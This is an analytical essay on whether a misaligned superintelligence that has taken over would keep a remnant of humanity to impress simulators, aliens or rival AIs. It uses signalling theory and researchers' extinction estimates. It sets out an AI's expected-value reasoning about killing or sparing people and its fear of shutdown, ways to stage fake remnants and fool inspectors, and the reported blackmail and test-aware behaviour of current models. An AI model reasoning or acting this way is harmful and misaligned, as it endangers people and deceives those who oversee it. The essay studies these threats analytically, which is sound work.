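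He also gave estimates in the forum exchange about giving everyone an apartment. He thought a young AI should put at least a 10 per cent chance on being in a simulation and about a 10 per cent chance on meeting aliens. In each case he gave 1 chance in 10 that preserving humans would make a difference. Each case therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and he described the 2 per cent total as a risk to the AI's survival that it could remove by sparing people. An AI that didn't survive would lose everything, so L is 1 and p × L is 0.02.

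If keeping the Earth intact took a billionth of what the AI owned, and we ignore R for now, the AI's expected gain would be 20 million times what it gave up. If Turchin's estimate were a million times too high, the expected gain would still be 20 times what it gave up. If the observers could take only a hundredth of what the AI owned, rather than destroy the AI, the expected gain would fall from 2 per cent of what it owned to 2 parts in 10,000, which is still far more than a billionth.

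These numbers are uncertain. Turchin's letter gives simulators a 0.5 per cent chance of mattering, half of what he allowed them in the forum. A more serious problem is that both estimates leave out observers who would think worse of the AI for sparing humans, such as a simulator looking for ruthlessness, and p has to be reduced to account for them. If they cancelled 95 per cent of the benefit, p would fall to 0.1 per cent, which is still a million times the share of resources the AI would give up by sparing the Earth. If they cancelled all of it, the AI would have no reason to keep anybody, however few resources that took. So the argument still works if the estimate of p is far too high, but only if p stays positive after the reduction. That depends on a guess that one kind of unknown observer outnumbers another, which is hard to support with evidence.

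Turchin's critic in that exchange also said that the benefit may exceed the cost, but the AI has to know or believe this when it decides, and he saw no reason to be sure that any particular AI would. Matolcsi similarly worries that an AI could be shrewd about politics and deception but unwilling to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen.

### Which remnant the AI would choose

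The same comparison applies to each step up to a remnant that uses more resources. The AI should keep the whole Earth rather than a habitat only if the extra chance of satisfying an observer, multiplied by the loss it avoids, exceeds the value of the extra resources plus the added danger. If an observer could take everything the AI has, raising the chance of satisfying it by one in a billion is enough to justify the resources needed to keep the planet, so resource use alone gives the AI very little reason to choose a smaller remnant.

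But suppose every observer who would accept an intact Earth would also accept a habitat of ten thousand people. Then the AI gains nothing by preserving the rest of the planet, and it won't give up even a billionth of its resources to do so. If observers would accept brain data in a vault just as readily, the AI gains nothing from the habitat either. A misaligned AI keeping humans for display would therefore move down the table until the next option was one that some important observer might reject. How far down that is depends on what observers count as good treatment, and on whether an act that takes so few resources would impress them at all.

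Matolcsi favours the version of Nelson's scheme that offers a reward instead of a threat. He would give a simulated AI ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, minus an amount proportional to how many it killed while taking over. The AI would get two planets if it killed most people but permanently left some population alive and free. It would get up to two if it killed everyone physically but ran their uploads in a virtual world, as long as the uploads had experiences like those of the originals.

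An AI could use this list to work out how few people it needs to spare. Suppose that keeping a small free population takes almost no resources, and that leaving the Earth alone means giving up one planet, which the AI loses only if it is not in a simulation. Compared with keeping the small population, sparing everyone then gains the AI eight planets if it is in a simulation and loses it one if it is not. Sparing everyone is worth doing if the AI thinks it has more than a 1 in 9 chance of being in one of these simulations. Otherwise, the AI does better to keep only the small population, which still gets it two planets if it is in a simulation.

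An AI that can't guess the observers' standards might keep the Earth as insurance, since doing so would take so few of its resources. It could also store people now and decide later. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that stored copies are the most flexible thing to keep, because the AI could trade them with the widest range of beings and could always rebuild the Solar System if somebody asked. Storing people would disappoint only observers who insisted that human life should have continued without a break. Greenblatt thinks that uploads, once made, would probably not stay in storage, since running some of them would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough.

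The table's order may be wrong for an AI that has just taken over. Turchin notes that scanning brains is expensive for a very young AI. His critic replied that freezing or chemically preserving them would become cheap long before apartments in space did, so the first remnant such an AI could afford might be a warehouse of preserved brains.

### A billionth of the universe is still a galaxy

Greenblatt argues that an AI which cared about humans very slightly could spare the resources to save them. One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still a galaxy of a hundred billion stars (about fifteen galaxies, on Ord's figures). The commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who spends his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly liked having humans around could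 always prefer some other use of a galaxy to an Earth full of people.

Greenblatt replied that someone who cares slightly about a cause might give it a fixed share of their wealth however rich they became, or a fixed amount, which would be a shrinking share as they got richer. Humans are safe only with an AI that gives a fixed share. He finds this kind of caring fairly natural, and observes that even people with broadly utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another commenter thought the idea "absolutely bonkers" as a prediction about a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored scale in this way would also be worse at getting things done.

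The objection is weaker against keeping humans as proof of good treatment, because the AI only has to fear losing something, not like humans. If an observer might take a share of everything the AI owns, the expected loss grows with the AI's holdings, just as the price of a galaxy does. An AI that values galaxies purely by number should still give up one to remove a 2 per cent chance of losing 15 billion, since the expected loss is 300 million.

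The objection does apply to displaying humans as proof when the observer can offer only a fixed reward, because gaining ten planets does not make up for losing three galaxies. Matolcsi accepts this, and says that the simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose by waiting and promise it considerably more. He thinks enough people would want to protect their friends and families that the successful civilisation would set aside 1 part in 10 million of its resources for such rewards.

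Turchin expects an AI to gain less from killing humans as it grows. Killing them may be very useful during the takeover and while the AI is building a Dyson sphere, but he puts the relative gain at around a trillionth once the sphere is finished and around 10⁻³⁵ for an AI that controls a galaxy. His critic answered that the falling share is misleading because a more advanced AI can also do more with each tonne of matter. Turchin replied that extra matter is unlikely to change the AI's fate, since its fate can't change a hundred billion times as it explores a hundred billion stars. A bad encounter with another power could change it, so he compares what the AI gives up by keeping humans with a risk to its survival, rather than with the value of one more star.

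Yudkowsky also argues that if Arnault spent $77 apiece on random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend it on. A remnant kept for display isn't a random purchase, but an AI that can imagine observers who care about its makers can also imagine observers with countless other concerns, so it needs some reason to rank this precaution above the rest.

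Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason slight kindness might not be enough, since for some AIs a month's delay might mean losing more than 1 part in a million. He adds that very impatient AIs are also less likely to bother taking over. A loss of a millionth is still well below Turchin's 2 per cent. But an impatient AI also cares less about distant observers. If it valued each year just 0.01 per cent less than the one before, it would give practically no weight to meeting aliens a million years from now. Only observers who might act soon, such as rival AIs or simulators, could influence it.

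### Humans as a danger

Because C is so small, the AI's choice depends on R. On Turchin's figures, the AI should get rid of humans if keeping them adds more than about 2 percentage points to its chance of losing everything. Soares thinks the AI has good reason to fear humans, because people who have built one superintelligence can build another.

Participants in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* answered that guarding people would take few resources. One suggested several superintelligent AI police for every human, who would also help to run the habitat. They would not need much compared with the humans, and they would use the same machinery as the rest of the AI's society. Even if the guards used a hundred times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use, they would take only about 2 parts in 10¹³ of the sun's output. Christiano thought that a moderately advanced civilisation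 could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, R is about as small as C, and 2 per cent easily exceeds them both.

These answers apply to an AI that already controls everything. Before then, people can still switch it off, and Turchin says that for a young AI, being switched off is about a billion times worse than doing without human atoms. He argues that killing people is still a poor way to prevent a shutdown. An attempt at mass killing would provoke much more resistance, and an AI inclined to try it would probably be shut down early. The AI would do better to build its own infrastructure until no human weapon could hurt it, and meanwhile to sell people what they want, such as treatments for ageing.

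Greenblatt also thinks that a bloodless takeover might suit the AI. He says human coups kill surprisingly few people and often succeed better that way. Others replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI does not. One of them thought that releasing an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep industry running would simplify every later part of the AI's plan. Matolcsi, who is more hopeful about simulations than almost anyone in this debate, concedes that his scheme won't prevent killing that helps the AI take over. It might stop an AI from bombing Papua New Guinea for no reason, but not from bombing the United States if that improves its chance of winning the whole universe.

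Sheltering people is harder to justify if AIs are competing. An AI racing another to claim the Solar System could lose the race by pausing for a month, whereas without a rival the pause would lose it only 1 part in 60 billion. If the pause raises its chance of defeat by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is about three billion times larger, and Turchin's 2 per cent is no longer enough to justify the pause. He accepts that his letter would mostly fail in a war between AIs, except for the advice that both sides should cooperate in case someone is testing them.

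Turchin does argue that a young AI is especially likely to be in a test, because simulating it is simpler than simulating a mature AI and more useful to whoever wants to test AIs. An AI is therefore most likely to be under test when it is most tempted to kill, so in the rule, p rises at the same time as R. The argument applies only to simulators, and Turchin doesn't estimate how much p rises, so it's unclear whether the rise is enough.

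Killing most people and keeping a few would remove much of the conflict between p and R. Five hundred people in a sealed base can't launch missiles or build a rival superintelligence, and stored brain data can't do anything. Display therefore gives a frightened young AI much less reason to spare the rest of humanity than to preserve some people or records. Levin makes a similar argument from the human side in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026). If people saw the oceans about to boil, he argues, they would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI while they still could, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He sees few ways for an AI to kill billions and then leave the others in place.

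### What researchers expect after a takeover

Several of these writers have estimated how many people would survive. Their estimates cover every motive for sparing humans, including kindness and trade, and nobody has estimated the effect of display separately. They also define survival differently.

Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimates. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with humans that they largely keep. If this happens, he expects about 50 per cent of people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. Redwood Research published the essay with a subtitle describing extinction as unlikely, which here means a chance of about one in four.

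He reaches these figures by adding up three causes:

- Industrial growth has about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone.
- A desire to kill people, or to do something to them that is as bad as killing, has about an 8 per cent chance of causing mass death and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.
- The takeover itself kills about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction, in the cases where industrial growth doesn't kill everyone.

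His definition of death includes changing people drastically without their consent and uploading people who would object even after thinking it over. An upload that is never run also counts as dead. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die, in this sense, within 300 years. Simulated people whom the AI creates later, with no real connection to anyone now living, don't count as survivors. If an AI killed all humans and then simulated new ones to impress aliens, that would count as extinction in his figures.

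He has revised his estimates more than once. The 40 and 20 per cent estimates in the earlier discussion were his, but before an edit, the same comment gave a 50 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die, and a two-thirds chance that, in that case, everyone would. In the comments on his 2025 essay, he raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people from 25 to about 35 per cent, and gave about 25 per cent for something effectively like extinction. If the second figure also refers to industrial growth, which seems likely, his total for extinction should rise to about a third, but he did not give a new total. He said that part of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

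Christiano estimated a roughly even chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, which could mean two billion or eight. Greenblatt's 50 per cent is an average share of the population rather than the chance of an event, so the match between the two numbers is a coincidence. Christiano also thought that simple indifference was a less likely cause than conflict or an AI with some particular reason to want humans gone.

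Soares gave no figure in that discussion. He thinks it unlikely that people would live on confined to the Solar System. He also counts humanity as dead if the AI replaces it with a version altered to suit the AI's taste, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it to remove suffering. Matolcsi says that Soares and Yudkowsky tell people there is an over 90 per cent chance that AI will kill their children.

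In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), James D. Miller, who co-wrote the 2023 letter to a future superintelligence, cautiously estimates humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. He doesn't limit his estimate to cases where a misaligned AI takes over, so it isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's. His hopes also depend more on the AI's self-interest than the other writers' do. He thinks humanity's best chance is that even an unaligned superintelligence might see a practical benefit in preserving people and sharing a small part of the universe with them.

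Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people and an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers both extinction and a tiny fraction of humanity living powerless in zoo-like conditions. He reckons this comes to about 89 per cent of people dying if an AI does take over. His estimate doesn't separate extinction from the survival of a small captive population, which is what an AI might keep for display.

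Greenblatt comes closest to dividing his estimate by motive. He thinks there is about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than 1 part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He thinks there is about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason, provided they care about trade with distant or unreachable agents and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Asked how much of his optimism came from each, he answered "maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic", and added that he wasn't sure. His trade category includes aliens and simulators who would reward the AI for sparing people, but he doesn't list observers who merely want to know what the AI is like.

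## Can an act this cheap prove anything about the AI's character?

An AI that plans to betray its partners can build a habitat for humans as easily as one that plans to keep its word. If both kinds of AI build habitats, an observer who finds humans alive can't tell from that which kind it has met.

The observer wants to know whether the AI is trustworthy, meaning here that it keeps bargains even when it could get away with breaking them. Nobody can see that trait from a distance, so the observer has to infer it from what the AI has done. Economists studying job applicants and biologists studying peacocks have faced the same problem, and have worked out when an action reveals a hidden trait.

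### Job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see their education, though, and Spence asks when education would reveal anything about their productivity.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but the same amount of it costs a better worker half as much as a weaker one, counting money, time and effort. The employer believes anyone with at least a certain amount of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly.

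If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, a better worker gives up 0.75 to earn 2 and ends up with 1.25, more than the 1 offered to workers without the education. A weaker worker would give up 1.5 and end up with 0.5, so he goes without it. Only the better workers get the education, so the employer's belief is correct. Spence shows that this works for any requirement between 1 and 2.

Now suppose the employer requires only 0.2 units and half of the applicants are better workers. A weaker worker can give up 0.2 to earn 2, so everyone gets the education. The employer soon notices that educated workers are worth only 1.5 on average and cuts their pay to 1.5. Everyone still gets the education, because the employer would assume that anyone without it was worth 1. This is pooling, in which good and bad types send the same signal. No one applies without the education, so the employer never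 finds out whether that assumption is right.

Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal costs the better type less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it.

A remnant resembles the 0.2 requirement. On the figures in the previous section, keeping the whole Earth takes about a billionth of an AI's resources, while Turchin estimates that the AI gains about 2 per cent by satisfying observers. Even if an untrustworthy AI had to give up a thousand times as much as a trustworthy one to keep the Earth, it would lose only a millionth of its resources for a gain 20,000 times as large. To deter only untrustworthy AIs, a remnant would have to make them give up more than 2 per cent of everything they could get, and make trustworthy AIs give up less than that.

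The forum essay on preserving progenitors compares an AI that preserves a small remnant of humanity to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny part of a fortune to gain a good name, and suggests that much greater generosity would be a more reliable signal. But if a trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one would each lose 3 per cent of their resources by giving humans 3 per cent of the universe, and each gain 2 per cent from being trusted, neither will do it. The trustworthy AI would do it only if it had another reason to, most obviously that it cared about the people, and in that case it wouldn't be keeping them for display.

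An observer can learn a little from when the AI had to decide. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. An AI's treatment of its makers begins as a signal but ends up more like an index, because the AI can't undo an extinction when an alien fleet arrives. It has to decide how to treat them before it knows whether anyone will ever check. An observer who finds humans alive therefore has some reason to think that the AI took distant possibilities seriously from the start.

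### Peacocks

Biologists faced a similar puzzle over showy ornaments. A long train makes it harder for a peacock to survive, yet peahens prefer long ones. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that the ornament works because it is a handicap, and that a male who survives despite it has shown his quality. Grafen turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990). He proved that such signalling can be stable under fairly general conditions, and noted the parallel with signalling models in economics.

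Grafen's result includes a condition much like Spence's. As Fromhage (2022) explains it in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, honesty is stable only if a little more advertising harms a worse male more than it harms a better one. Grafen put the idea more dramatically, writing that persuasive signalling "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste".

Many biologists now reject Zahavi's handicap principle, which claims that a signal must be wasteful to be honest. If the principle were right, keeping a remnant of humans could prove nothing about the AI, because it would waste almost nothing. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the idea erroneous and try to explain how it became so widely accepted. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that trade-offs explain honest signals better than costs or handicaps do. Critics of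 the principle say an honest animal may give up little or nothing to send its signal, as long as a dishonest one would lose by copying it. Waste also isn't enough to keep a signal honest, since honest and dishonest animals may both send a wasteful signal.

So the low price of a remnant doesn't settle the matter. A cheap remnant could still be informative if some kinds of AI would find it expensive, and a few probably would:

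- Spence counts psychological costs as well as money and time. An AI that positively wanted humans dead would lose a lot, by its own standards, by keeping them alive.
- An AI in a great hurry would lose more than others by pausing to build shelters, and distant observers would matter less to it.
- An AI that was afraid of humans, or in a close race with a rival, might risk everything by sparing them.

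An observer who found a thriving human population could therefore be fairly confident that the AI wasn't determined to kill its makers and wasn't extremely impatient. Patience matters because an AI that values future dealings has more reason to honour present ones. But an indifferent AI with plenty of time and no rivals could keep such a population as easily as a trustworthy AI could, so finding one doesn't rule out indifference, which is what a weaker civilisation has most reason to fear.

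### What an observer should conclude

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer believes 10 per cent of AIs are trustworthy. Trustworthy AIs keep humans alive 99.9 per cent of the time. The rest do so 90 per cent of the time, because keeping humans takes few resources and most of these AIs have thought about observers.

Out of 10,000 AIs, 1,000 are trustworthy, and 999 of those keep humans. Of the 9,000 others, 8,100 keep humans and 900 don't.

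| | Trustworthy | Others | Chance that the AI is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Humans alive | 999 | 8,100 | about 11% |
| No humans | 1 | 900 | about 0.1% |

Finding humans raises the observer's estimate from 10 to about 11 per cent, while finding none lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that an observer is considering a deal that it will profit from if the AI is trustworthy and lose by if it isn't. If it knows nothing about what happened to the AI's makers, the deal is worth making when the possible gain is more than 9 times the possible loss. That threshold falls to about 8.1 if the observer finds humans alive, and rises to 900 if it finds none. By keeping humans, an AI persuades the few observers whose ratio is between 8.1 and 9, and avoids losing all those between 9 and 900. Under these assumptions, a remnant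 that takes few resources to keep protects the AI's reputation much more than it improves it.

Finding humans would be stronger evidence that an AI is trustworthy if fewer untrustworthy AIs kept them as a precaution. If only 10 per cent did, 900 untrustworthy AIs would have humans, as would the 999 trustworthy ones. Finding humans would then raise the observer's estimate that the AI is trustworthy to about 53 per cent.

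If Turchin's letter persuaded untrustworthy AIs to keep humans, it would move the world from something like the second case towards something like the first, and observers would learn less from each habitat they found. The letter could still work, because not keeping humans would still count against an AI. An AI without humans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being trustworthy in the first case and about a 0.01 per cent chance in the second, so an observer would be very wary of it in both.

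The strength of the bad mark depends heavily on the 99.9 per cent figure. If trustworthy AIs kept humans only 95 per cent of the time, 50 of the 1,000 would have no humans to show. An observer who found none would still put the chance that the AI was trustworthy at about 5 per cent, roughly half the starting figure. A trustworthy AI might have no humans because they died in a war it didn't start, or because they changed themselves so much that an alien wouldn't recognise them. It might also deal honestly with its equals and simply not care about humans. If trustworthy AIs were only as likely as the others to keep humans, the observer would learn nothing about an AI's trustworthiness from whether it had kept them.

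### From sparing the weak to keeping bargains

Turchin and his forum critic disagree mainly about whether trustworthy AIs would almost always spare their makers. Turchin hopes that preserving one's creators will be a Nash equilibrium among paperclip maximizers, meaning that none could do better by changing its behaviour if the others kept to theirs. Each would see that the others had spared their makers and conclude that those AIs were worth dealing with.

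AIs sparing their makers could be an equilibrium. If every other AI refuses to deal with those that destroyed their makers, an AI does better to spare its own. But it is also an equilibrium if every AI destroys its makers and nobody minds, because an AI that spared its makers would then give up resources for nothing. Spence's job market model also has more than one equilibrium, since any education requirement between 1 and 2 units would confirm the employer's beliefs about which workers are more productive.

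Turchin needs a reason why AIs would settle on his equilibrium and not the other. He argues that benevolence is a Schelling point, an option that people choose without consulting one another because it stands out. The critic thought Turchin had misunderstood the term, but his idea has some merit if he applies it to makers and not to benevolence in general. Almost every AI began as something that others made and could switch off, though it may never have owned a planet or fought a war. If strangers were looking for one event in each other's past to compare, that beginning would be a natural choice.

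An AI that refuses to trade with AIs that destroyed their makers also gives up the profit from trading, so it has a selfish reason to refuse only if those AIs really are more likely to cheat. The critic denies that they are. He says a human may feel that being nice to humans who can offer nothing is similar to cooperating with superintelligent trading partners, but an AI could easily do one without the other.

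Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critic. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the AI to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who saw him would decide he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. They also describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They expect the humans there to end up in charge whatever the law says, presumably without becoming less honest with one another.

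*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, supports the same view by pointing out that European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. Those powers already had imperfect reputations, and the damage to their standing evidently didn't deter them. Other European governments kept signing treaties with them. The example only partly supports the critic's side, since the essay also notes that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously and that the scope of honour varies a lot between cultures. People, at least, do not seem to be equally trustworthy toward everyone.

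The prisoner's dilemma provides a mathematical example of an agent that cooperates with some and exploits others. In the dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to inform on the other. They get two years each if both stay silent and three each if both inform. If only one informs, he gets one year and the other gets four. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work wrote programs that play this game after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Another, PrudentBot, also cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers" that it can safely exploit.

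An observer who saw PrudentBot betray a sucker would be wrong to expect the same treatment if the two could read each other's code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a used-car salesman who sells working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Soares's imagined AI with a hidden password would treat aliens like the mechanics and humans like everyone else.

The best case for the other side is Guive Assadi's argument for letting AIs own property. His *The case for AI property rights* says that taking other people's property by force is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next if it becomes normal. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he argues that AIs that came to rely on the same property system as people would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans.

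In his argument, other AIs object to the precedent an AI sets by robbing humans, whether or not that AI has a bad character. They could try to limit the precedent by agreeing that AIs have rights and humans don't, just as people respect each other's property and still take eggs from hens. But an AI may expect newer AIs to make it obsolete one day, and it can't be sure they will draw the line in its favor. A rule that protects everyone who once had power and lost it would suit it better.

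That gives some observers a reason to care about humans that doesn't depend on the two traits going together. It applies best to AIs that share a legal system with humans before any takeover, and to AIs that expect to be overtaken. An alien superintelligence that has never dealt with Earth would lose little if Earth's property system collapsed. It might still want a similar interstellar rule if it thought someone stronger was out there.

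Spence made a related point about education, which might be a good signal for some kinds of work and not others, depending on which ability makes it easier to acquire. Likewise, an observer may learn something useful from a remnant about how the AI will treat it if it loses a war to the AI, but very little about whether the AI will deliver goods on time.

### Good behaviour under observation

Turchin's own letter gives a reason not to rely on a display of benevolence. He distinguishes general benevolence, which he describes as sincere and similar to unconditional love for all beings, from the benevolence that an AI "could demonstrate to an outside observer for some practical reasons". He thinks the second kind is much less reliable because it will stop as soon as nobody can check.

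But the emulated benevolence his letter asks for is mostly of the second kind, so an observer who accepts his distinction should be suspicious of the result.

Present AI models sometimes behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and the experiment tested whether the model would use the affair to blackmail him. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test.

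The gap doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model behave better, since the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported more direct evidence in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they found that knowing they were being evaluated reduced models' covert misbehaviour, and not knowing increased it.

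These experiments show that a system can behave much better when it thinks it is being observed, which was already a reasonable worry. They are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would decide whether to keep ten thousand people alive. The models were in short, artificial scenarios and weren't thinking about aliens, and nobody knows whether later systems will behave the same way.

An observer could respond by looking at what the AI did when it thought nobody would find out. Simulators are well placed to do this, since they control what the AI sees. But Nelson's scheme depends on making rogue AIs suspect a test, and an AI that suspects a test reveals less about its character than one that believes it is alone. Simulations advertised to deter AIs are therefore less useful for learning what an AI is like. Turchin says that hints of a simulation can't be too obvious, or the AI will only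 pretend to be benevolent and the test will be pointless.

Insincere good behaviour may still be useful to an observer. An AI that keeps humans only because someone might be watching has shown that it worries about its reputation, which would also give it a reason to treat the observer well. A small civilisation that fell into its power could hope for a habitat of its own, but only while the AI thought others might still be watching. A civilisation at the edge of the AI's territory, with stronger neighbours beyond it, would therefore be safer than the last independent civilisation within the AI's reach.

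### Inspecting minds instead

Turchin's critic also objects that an AI will want the signal that takes the fewest resources. If it could prove cryptographically that it cooperates, using a fraction of a joule, he sees no reason why it would preserve its creators.

The mind inspection that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would be one such method. If inspection proved hard, they add, AIs might redesign themselves so that other AIs could easily see that they were trustworthy. Or two AIs could jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted, and gradually hand it power until it could carry out their agreement. Humans couldn't take part in any of this, because they can't tell a trustworthy design from one that will cheat them.

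An observer would learn far more from any of these methods than from a remnant, because the AI's mind determines how it will behave towards the observer, while its treatment of humans is one old decision about somebody else. If two AIs can use these methods when they first meet, there is little reason to keep humans as proof, at least where the observer is another superintelligence.

The forum essay on preserving progenitors replies that opening one's mind to a stranger is dangerous. It could reveal the AI's goals and abilities, along with weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The stranger may also be more advanced, and able to present a mind that looks honest while hiding what it wants. An AI that expects most aliens to have failed at alignment has particular reason to be careful. Surviving humans are outside the AI's mind, so an observer can examine them without either side exposing itself.

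Inspection might not work. A commenter elsewhere on the forum imagined an AI whose main computers run one program until an alien scanner comes near, then rewrite themselves to run another. Formal proofs have limits too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no known theorem is both provable about an AI acting in an unfamiliar world and strong enough to guarantee that it will behave well. Their work on FairBot uses proof as a simplified stand-in for reasoning in general, and they don't expect real AIs to rely on it. The observer would also need to know how the AI will behave after it has grown and altered itself, which is harder than checking what it intends now.

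But these difficulties show only that inspection isn't a complete solution, and the alternative is weak. The forum essay calls preserved humans a signal that would be hard to fake without keeping them, but concedes that keeping them may take too few resources to signal anything in particular. Even if an AI couldn't fake them (the next section discusses whether it could), the example above implies that an observer would think only slightly better of an AI that has humans and much worse of one that doesn't.

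The third AI also avoids much of the danger, because neither side has to let the other inspect its mind or hand over everything at once. Each can give up a small amount of power and stop if the other cheats. Cautious traders could do the same with ordinary goods, starting with exchanges too small to matter. After a few thousand trades, each side would have a record of how the other had treated it, and the treatment of humans on Earth would hardly count as evidence.

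A remnant would therefore matter most at first contact, before any such record exists, when an observer has to decide whether to trade or attack. It would matter more to weaker observers, who couldn't inspect a superintelligence or help to design another one and would have little other evidence. But these observers also have the least to offer the AI and the least power to hurt it. The AI's best reason to care what they think is that it has to decide what to do with humanity before it knows how strong the strangers it meets will be.

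## Could observers tell a real remnant from a staged one?

In *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, a proto.life profile, Turchin claims that alien AIs will judge an AI from Earth by how it behaved in earlier interactions. But most of what they learn about that behavior will come from the AI itself, and an AI that killed everyone would still have good reason to show them a habitat of happy humans.

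A staged remnant is one that an AI has invented, recreated, selected or altered to mislead observers. It wouldn't fool whoever runs a simulation, who can look up what happened inside it, or a rival AI on Earth, which would have been there at the time. Aliens are the observers most likely to be fooled, because they will encounter the AI late and probably far from Earth. If the AI's probes met them a hundred million light years away, sending an inspector to the habitat and waiting for a report would take at least 200 million years. Until then, the aliens would have to rely on recordings and whatever the probe had on board.

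### Four ways to stage a remnant

Turchin's forum critic described the boldest way to stage a remnant. An AI meets a civilisation of "octopods", who have tentacles but are otherwise about as close to humans as aliens could be, and who have built a friendly AI. The first AI ignores its real past and invents a tentacled species that octopods will find more appealing than humans. It grows some of these beings and presents them as the species it has looked after all along.

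An octopod inspector would meet living creatures who might sincerely believe their own history. It could wonder why they looked so much like octopods, and it could look for their relatives and ancestors. Humans share most of their genes with chimpanzees and many with yeast, and their ancestors left bones in the ground. An invented species would have no relatives or ancestors unless the AI invented those too. The AI could explain the missing evidence by saying it had turned the planet and its fossils into factories, and that might be true.

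One of Turchin's two replies was that the octopods' AI would have similar capabilities and might recognise the lie, so cheating would be risky and gain little. This is plausible if the two AIs are equally capable, although the forger may have had millions of years to prepare and controls most of what the inspector sees. It is much less plausible when the observers are weaker than the forger, and a remnant would matter most to those observers.

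His other reply works for weak observers too. Humans have been leaking radio signals into space for about a century, and nothing the AI sends later can overtake them. Octopods who had picked up old television broadcasts would know that the AI's makers had no tentacles. Suppose the AI takes control a hundred years after the first strong broadcasts and sends out probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The broadcasts would reach a civilisation 10,000 light years away about 200 years before the probes, and one a million light years away about 10,000 years before them.

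A television broadcast spreads in all directions and is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance, so it may fade into the background noise long before it reaches anybody. Turchin suggested deliberately sending messages to aliens, which he compared to a crime victim shouting the attacker's name out of the window. Even if no police come, the attacker may lose interest in a murder that others could now trace to him. A focused beam would carry further than television, but only towards the stars it was aimed at.

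Old broadcasts are less useful if the AI displays real humans. Suppose it kills everyone, stores their genomes and culture, and grows a new population when it notices visitors approaching. This would save it from guarding people for millions of years. An inspector would see humans who matched the old broadcasts, perhaps too closely. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations, so after a million years in a habitat, people should differ noticeably from those of the twenty-first century. But a careful AI could add the missing mutations to the genomes. Questioning the people wouldn't help much either, because they would honestly repeat whatever history the AI had taught them.

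The 2023 letter to a future superintelligence suggests that aliens might be able to tell recently created humans from survivors, either because they had received radio signals from Earth or because they were already watching it. Watching would provide much better evidence. Radio would show what people were like before the signals stopped, but an observer with a good enough telescope could follow the takeover itself, because the AI can't overtake the light from it.

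An AI could also keep only the people who minded captivity least. If it spared 500 placid volunteers and killed everyone else, an inspector would find real survivors, descended without a break from the AI's makers, who would truthfully say in private that they were content. The evidence against the AI would be the missing people, so the inspector would have to ask how many humans there had once been and what had happened to them. Old broadcasts might show how many there had been, but the AI could blame a war or a plague for the deaths, and after enough generations the survivors might believe that too.

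The hardest kind of staging to expose is one in which the AI has changed people's brains so that they approve of how it treats them. A friend raised this possibility with the writer of the forum essay on preserving progenitors, asking, "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" The term "nerve-stapled" comes from a computer game in which rulers can forcibly pacify their workers.

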